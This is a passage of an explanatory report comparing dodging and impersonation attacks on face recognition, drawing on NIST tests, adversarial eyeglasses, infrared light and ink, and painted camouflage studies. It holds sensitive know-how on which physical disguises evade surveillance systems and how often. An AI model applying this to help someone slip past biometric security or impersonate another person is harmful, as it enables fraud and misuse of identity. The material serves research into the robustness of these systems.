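NIST used the impersonation attacks in both tasks, reasoning that someone who tries to look like another person is also trying not to look like themselves. This assumption is reasonable for a mask that covers the whole head, but less so for the faint digital alterations described earlier, because the altered images often matched both people.

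### What a reported rate should state

A reader can compare two attack rates only if each comes with the following facts:

- the attacker's goal, the recognition task, and whether success meant a score, a rank or both
- the unit (a frame, an attempt, a search or a visit), how many frames or attempts it contained, and how many of them had to succeed
- the threshold and the false match or false positive rate that it produced
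- the limit on the alteration, and what the attacker knew about the network
- the number of attackers and victims, how the researchers chose them, and any victims they gave up on
- the result for the same people without the attack
- how the researchers counted undetected faces and attacks that a detector caught
- the number of trials behind the percentage

Sharif and colleagues report most of these facts for their weakest impersonation, including that the glasses covered 10% of the image and that the classifier recognised the wearer in every image without the glasses. They did not measure success per visit.

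## Why dodging is usually easier, and when it is not

When researchers try both goals on the same system, dodging usually succeeds more often. The usual explanation makes four claims:

- Far more outcomes count as success for a dodger than for an impersonator.
- Almost any disturbance lowers a face's score against its own reference, while few disturbances raise its score against a chosen victim.
- A dodger needs less information, and can get away with a badly printed pattern or an unfamiliar network.
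- Match thresholds are usually high, which helps dodgers and hinders impersonators.

All four are true of some systems and some attackers, but each has exceptions.

### More ways to succeed

At a threshold of 0.356, the region an impersonator has to reach covers less than a million-billionth of the sphere of possible embeddings, whereas a dodger's embedding can fall almost anywhere in the rest.

A small region can still be close by. In the earlier angle example, with a threshold of 0.3, the victim's region was 17 degrees from the attacker's photograph, while the edge of the attacker's own region was 27 degrees away. A random jump across the sphere would almost always produce a dodge rather than an impersonation, but an attacker who can calculate a direction doesn't need to jump at random. Counting outcomes settles which attack is easier only on a fixed list, where every impersonation by a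 listed person is also a dodge. Even then, the advantage can be small. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which tested traffic-sign classifiers, found targeted attacks harder than untargeted ones on one collection of signs but about equally successful on another.

A 2018 experiment shows how much the starting distance matters. In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues used a cap to shine infrared light, which people cannot see but many cameras record, onto the wearer's face. They had full knowledge of the target network, FaceNet. For each of three attackers, they calculated how many people in Labeled Faces in the Wild the attacker could impersonate with a few spots of light. The table converts the paper's distances to cosine similarities, and the threshold on that scale was 0.38.

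| Victim's similarity to the attacker before the attack | Share of victims the attacker could match |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.38 | 73–76% |
| 0.23 to 0.30 | 47–48% |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | 14–19% |

They left out anyone below 0.15 and suggested that a group of attackers send the member who most resembles the victim. These figures are calculated. In a test with a real camera, one experimenter successfully impersonated all four victims, one of them narrowly, but all four came from the most similar group.

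Dodging with the same cap required no victim. With enough infrared light on the face, the software found no face in any frame of a five-second video, so it never compared any embeddings. An impersonator cannot benefit from a detection failure, and it counts as dodging only when the test covers the whole system. A single short video is also weak evidence for a 100% success rate.

### What ordinary disturbances do to the scores

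Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, measured how face masks affect recognition of people who are not attacking the system. They digitally added masks to border photographs and compared them with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Some algorithms that were competitive without masks missed 10% to 40% of masked pairs. The masks usually lowered the false match rate as well, by less than half.

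For the best algorithms, the mask made accidental dodging about 17 times as common and accidental impersonation slightly rarer. Similarly, in the 2019 eyeglass study, eyeglasses with no attack in them caused many people to be misidentified, but almost never as a chosen target. Still, the best algorithms of 2020 recognised about 95% of people with most of the face covered. Lowering the score helps a dodger only if it falls below the threshold.

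When NIST put masks on both photographs, most algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher at the same threshold, and many missed fewer genuine pairs than when only the probe was masked. The masks evidently made different people's embeddings more alike.

Grother gave further exceptions in June 2026. Face recognition works as expected within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of poses, lighting conditions and image quality. When people turned their heads to the side, more pairs of images of the same person fell below the threshold, and more pairs of images of different people reached it. Very low resolution also produced false matches. In one comparison involving a 32-by-24-pixel image, two different people received a high score.

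Such false matches are of little use to an impersonator. Suppose a disturbance raised the FMR from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a hundredfold increase like the largest NIST found when both faces were masked. The chance of matching one chosen victim would still be only 0.1%.

The same increase could be a serious problem for a dodger on a watchlist. With 1,000 people on the list, the chance of matching someone else on it would rise from about 1% to 63%. Someone who turns away from the camera may therefore avoid matching their own reference but still be flagged as another person on the list.

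### Knowledge and precision

An impersonator has to design an attack for a particular victim, but a dodger may be able to use a pattern that works for many people. Kaznacheev and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries to ArcFace to design their forehead patch, but that one design worked for every wearer and also worked against FaceNet. By contrast, *Adversarial Camouflage* describes an earlier make-up method for impersonation that needed photographs of both the attacker and the victim, and a separate design for each user.

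Dodging also tends to require less precision. In the infrared experiment, the dodger needed only enough light on the face. The impersonator had up to ten minutes per victim to adjust the lights, while software compared the result with the design. Positioning the lights by eye hardly ever worked for impersonation.

Random errors in a worn pattern matter less to a dodger than to an impersonator because they usually lower match scores. In 512 dimensions, a random error almost always moves the embedding at right angles to any given reference. If the error is half as long as the embedding, every score is about 11% lower after the system rescales the result to length 1. An impersonator's score of 0.39 against the victim falls to 0.35, which no longer matches at a threshold of 0.356. A dodger's score of 0.34 against their own reference falls to 0.30, which makes the dodge safer.

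Some errors are systematic. If the printer fades the pattern or the wearer puts it on crooked, the embedding may drift back towards the wearer's ordinary face, which hurts both kinds of attacker. *Adversarial Camouflage* tested this kind of imprecision by slightly changing the colours, widths and angles of its painted patterns. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on seven of the ten networks and by about four points on the other three.

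Dodgers do have the disadvantage of getting less feedback than impersonators. An impersonator who tries to unlock a phone learns immediately whether the attempt worked and can adjust it. A person who walks past a watchlist camera may find out that the disguise failed only when an officer approaches. The disguise also has to work in every frame the system checks.

### High and low thresholds

Large watchlists need a strict threshold, which makes dodging easier in one of the settings where attackers most want to dodge.

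A lenient threshold makes impersonation easier. In the tests of *Adv-TGD*, between 0.8% and 13.6% of photographs matched the chosen target before any attack, depending on the network and the dataset. At the highest rate, about one impersonator in seven would need no attack.

But a low threshold does not guarantee that impersonation succeeds more often. In *AdvFaces*, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019) trained a generator to make faint changes to photographs and tested the results on five face recognition systems at an FMR of one in 1,000. They trained it against a single network, so at least four of the five systems were not used in training.

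| System | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.7% | 20.9% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 20.2% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 24.3% |
| Commercial system A | 83.0% | 20.8% |
| Commercial system B | 60.7% | 19.9% |

At ArcFace's threshold of 0.28, impersonation requires a smaller move of the embedding than dodging does in the angle example, but dodging succeeded more than twice as often. The example assumes the attacker can move the embedding in the best direction, which is difficult on an unfamiliar network.

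This study's headline figures exaggerate the gap between dodging and impersonation. Deb and colleagues' abstract gives success rates "as high as" 97.22% for dodging and 24.30% for impersonation, but the dodging figure is for SphereFace and the impersonation figure is for ArcFace. On ArcFace alone, the gap was 40 percentage points instead of 73. The dodging rates also count as successes any genuine pairs that would have failed to match without an attack.

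### Two studies of near-infrared systems

Some login and access systems use near-infrared cameras, which work in the dark. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested dodging and impersonation on six networks for such cameras. Each network picked the most similar person from a fixed gallery, and the attackers knew its internals. Three people wore printed eyeglass frames in a dark room, and each had one random target per network. The researchers took ten images of each attempt.

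| Networks | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 98.33% | 77.77% |
| The five without a defence | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| The one with a defence | 96.66% | 36.66% |

The defence was to train the network on faces partly covered by adversarial patches. It more than halved the impersonation rate but hardly affected dogding. The study's overall impersonation rate of 77.77% includes the defended network, so it understates how well the attack worked on undefended ones.

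The defended network's 36.66% success rate comes from only three targets. One impersonation worked in all ten images, another in one image and the third in none. Across all six networks, 13 of the 18 impersonations worked in at least nine of ten images, while the other five worked in seven or fewer. Whether an impersonation worked in this experiment therefore depended mostly on the combination of attacker, victim and network.

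The digital tests in the same study support the claim about the number of outcomes. Dodging succeeded every time on every network. On one network design, impersonation succeeded 98.8% of the time with 10 people in the gallery, 95.0% with 100 and 91.0% with the full gallery of about 360. Impersonation also needed a more complex formula. A formula that only pulled the face towards the target worked in 84.4% of cases, and the rate reached 91.0% only when the formula also pushed the face away from the attacker and from everyone who scored close to the target.

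The printed glasses were much less effective against networks other than the one they were designed for. When Cohen and Sharif tested them on such networks, dodging succeeded in an average of 26% of images and impersonation in 12.5%, so dodging was still about twice as likely to succeed.

A newer comparison, *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (April 2025), used ink that absorbs infrared light and is invisible to people. It tested the ink digitally on four networks and three collections of photographs. The attacker did not know the networks' internals but could see the names and probabilities they returned. The paper also repeated the 2023 eyeglass attack for comparison. Each cell gives the average for dodging first and impersonation second.

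| Collection | Number of people | Ink, with queries | Glasses, known network | Glasses, unfamiliar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | 725 | 84% / 53% | 89% / 23% | 39% / 5% |
| BUAA | 150 | 71% / 39% | 94% / 93% | 31% / 22% |
| Oulu-CASIA | 80 | 83% / 63% | 89% / 86% | 43% / 30% |

Across all three collections, attacks with the ink succeeded 79% of the time at dodging and 52% at impersonation. The paper's text gives 65.45% for dodging, but that is the average of the two rates. All the tests judged success only by who ranked first in the gallery, which favours dodging.

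Dodging and impersonation were almost equally easy on the smaller collections when the attacker knew the network. The gap between them was large on CASIA, which has a longer list, but differences in how two teams ran the attack probably explain much of it. On the same collection and types of network, Cohen and Sharif's digital impersonations succeeded 53% to 91% of the time, while those in the 2025 repetition succeeded only 14% to 28% of the time.

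The researchers also filmed people with real ink on their faces. Randomly placed ink caused misidentification in about 46% of frames, compared with 82% for ink in the optimised shapes and positions. The rate for random ink varied from 14% on one network to 91% on another. The wearers turned their heads by up to 30 degrees, and the researchers reported no rate for bare faces making the same movements, so the pose may have caused some of these failures.

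*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, from March 2026, also reports both goals, but the results are not directly comparable because it measured evasion on whole-body pictures of pedestrians and impersonation on faces.

### When the attacker knows the network

Dodging loses much of its advantage over impersonation when the attacker has full knowledge of the network, especially if the attacker can edit a digital file. In the 2016 eyeglass study, changes to the whole face always achieved both dodging and impersonation. In the verification tests on known networks in RobFR and by Mahmoudifar, impersonation was usually easier.

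These results are consistent with the higher dodging rates on unfamiliar networks. On such networks, an attacker may find a change that disrupts recognition long before finding one that makes the network match a particular person.

### Casual disguise against recent algorithms

Recent algorithms tolerate disturbances that would have caused older ones to fail. In Grother's searches for a 2004 portrait among 12 million other people's photographs, the algorithms from about 2023 handled shadow, sunglasses and a head turned 50 or 60 degrees.

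The 2026 repeat used harder photographs. The successful full-profile search used a photograph taken ten years after the portrait, and another search succeeded with a photograph of the head tilted 55 degrees up or down.

Three photographs remained difficult, including the one whose search did not return the portrait in the first 50 places. For another, only one algorithm found the portrait, and it ranked it 15th. The search with the third photograph ranked the portrait first, but with a weak score. That would be enough for an investigator reading a list of candidates, but it might not trigger an alert on a watchlist with a strict threshold.

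This demonstration used one person's photographs, so it does not give a general success rate. At a NIST conference, the software developer ROC reported that several algorithms ranked the right person first in about 95% of searches that matched frontal and profile mugshots in a database of 1.6 million. Turning sideways would therefore have kept about one person in 20 out of first place in those searches, though mugshots are clearer than most surveillance images.

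### Painted faces in 2026

*Adversarial Camouflage*, published in March 2026, tested whether a designed pattern works better than a casual disguise. The researchers painted stripes or chevrons on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. They used ten networks to compare bare faces with a random pattern and two optimised ones. The table shows how accurately some of these networks recognised photographs of the same person.

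| Network | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

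The optimised pattern was clearly more effective than random paint, but five of the ten networks remained more than 90% accurate. The attack worked best against FaceNet, which dates from 2015 and was also the easiest system to dodge in *AdvFaces* and easier than ArcFace in the physical forehead-patch test. Dodging's reputation as the easier attack therefore probably comes partly from how often researchers have tested it on FaceNet.

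The effect had been much stronger in simulation. When the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26.2%, compared with 80.2% on real painted faces. On real faces, the paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not past it.

The test conditions made dodging difficult. The lighting was good, the researchers took all of each person's photographs on one day, and they set each network's threshold to suit that session's unpainted photographs. An older reference photograph or a stricter threshold could turn more of the lowered scores into failed matches, so the researchers expect the paint to work better in searches of very large galleries.

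They also report that several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern, and suggest that Face ID's strict threshold may be the cause. They do not say how many people tried. Face ID also uses infrared images, in which paint can look different, so the threshold may not be the whole explanation.

The paint has the advantages usually cited to explain why dodging is easier: one design works for everyone, it tolerates small errors, and nobody needs to know which network is in use. However, the researchers concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity. They present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive and do not promise that the wearer will go unrecognised.
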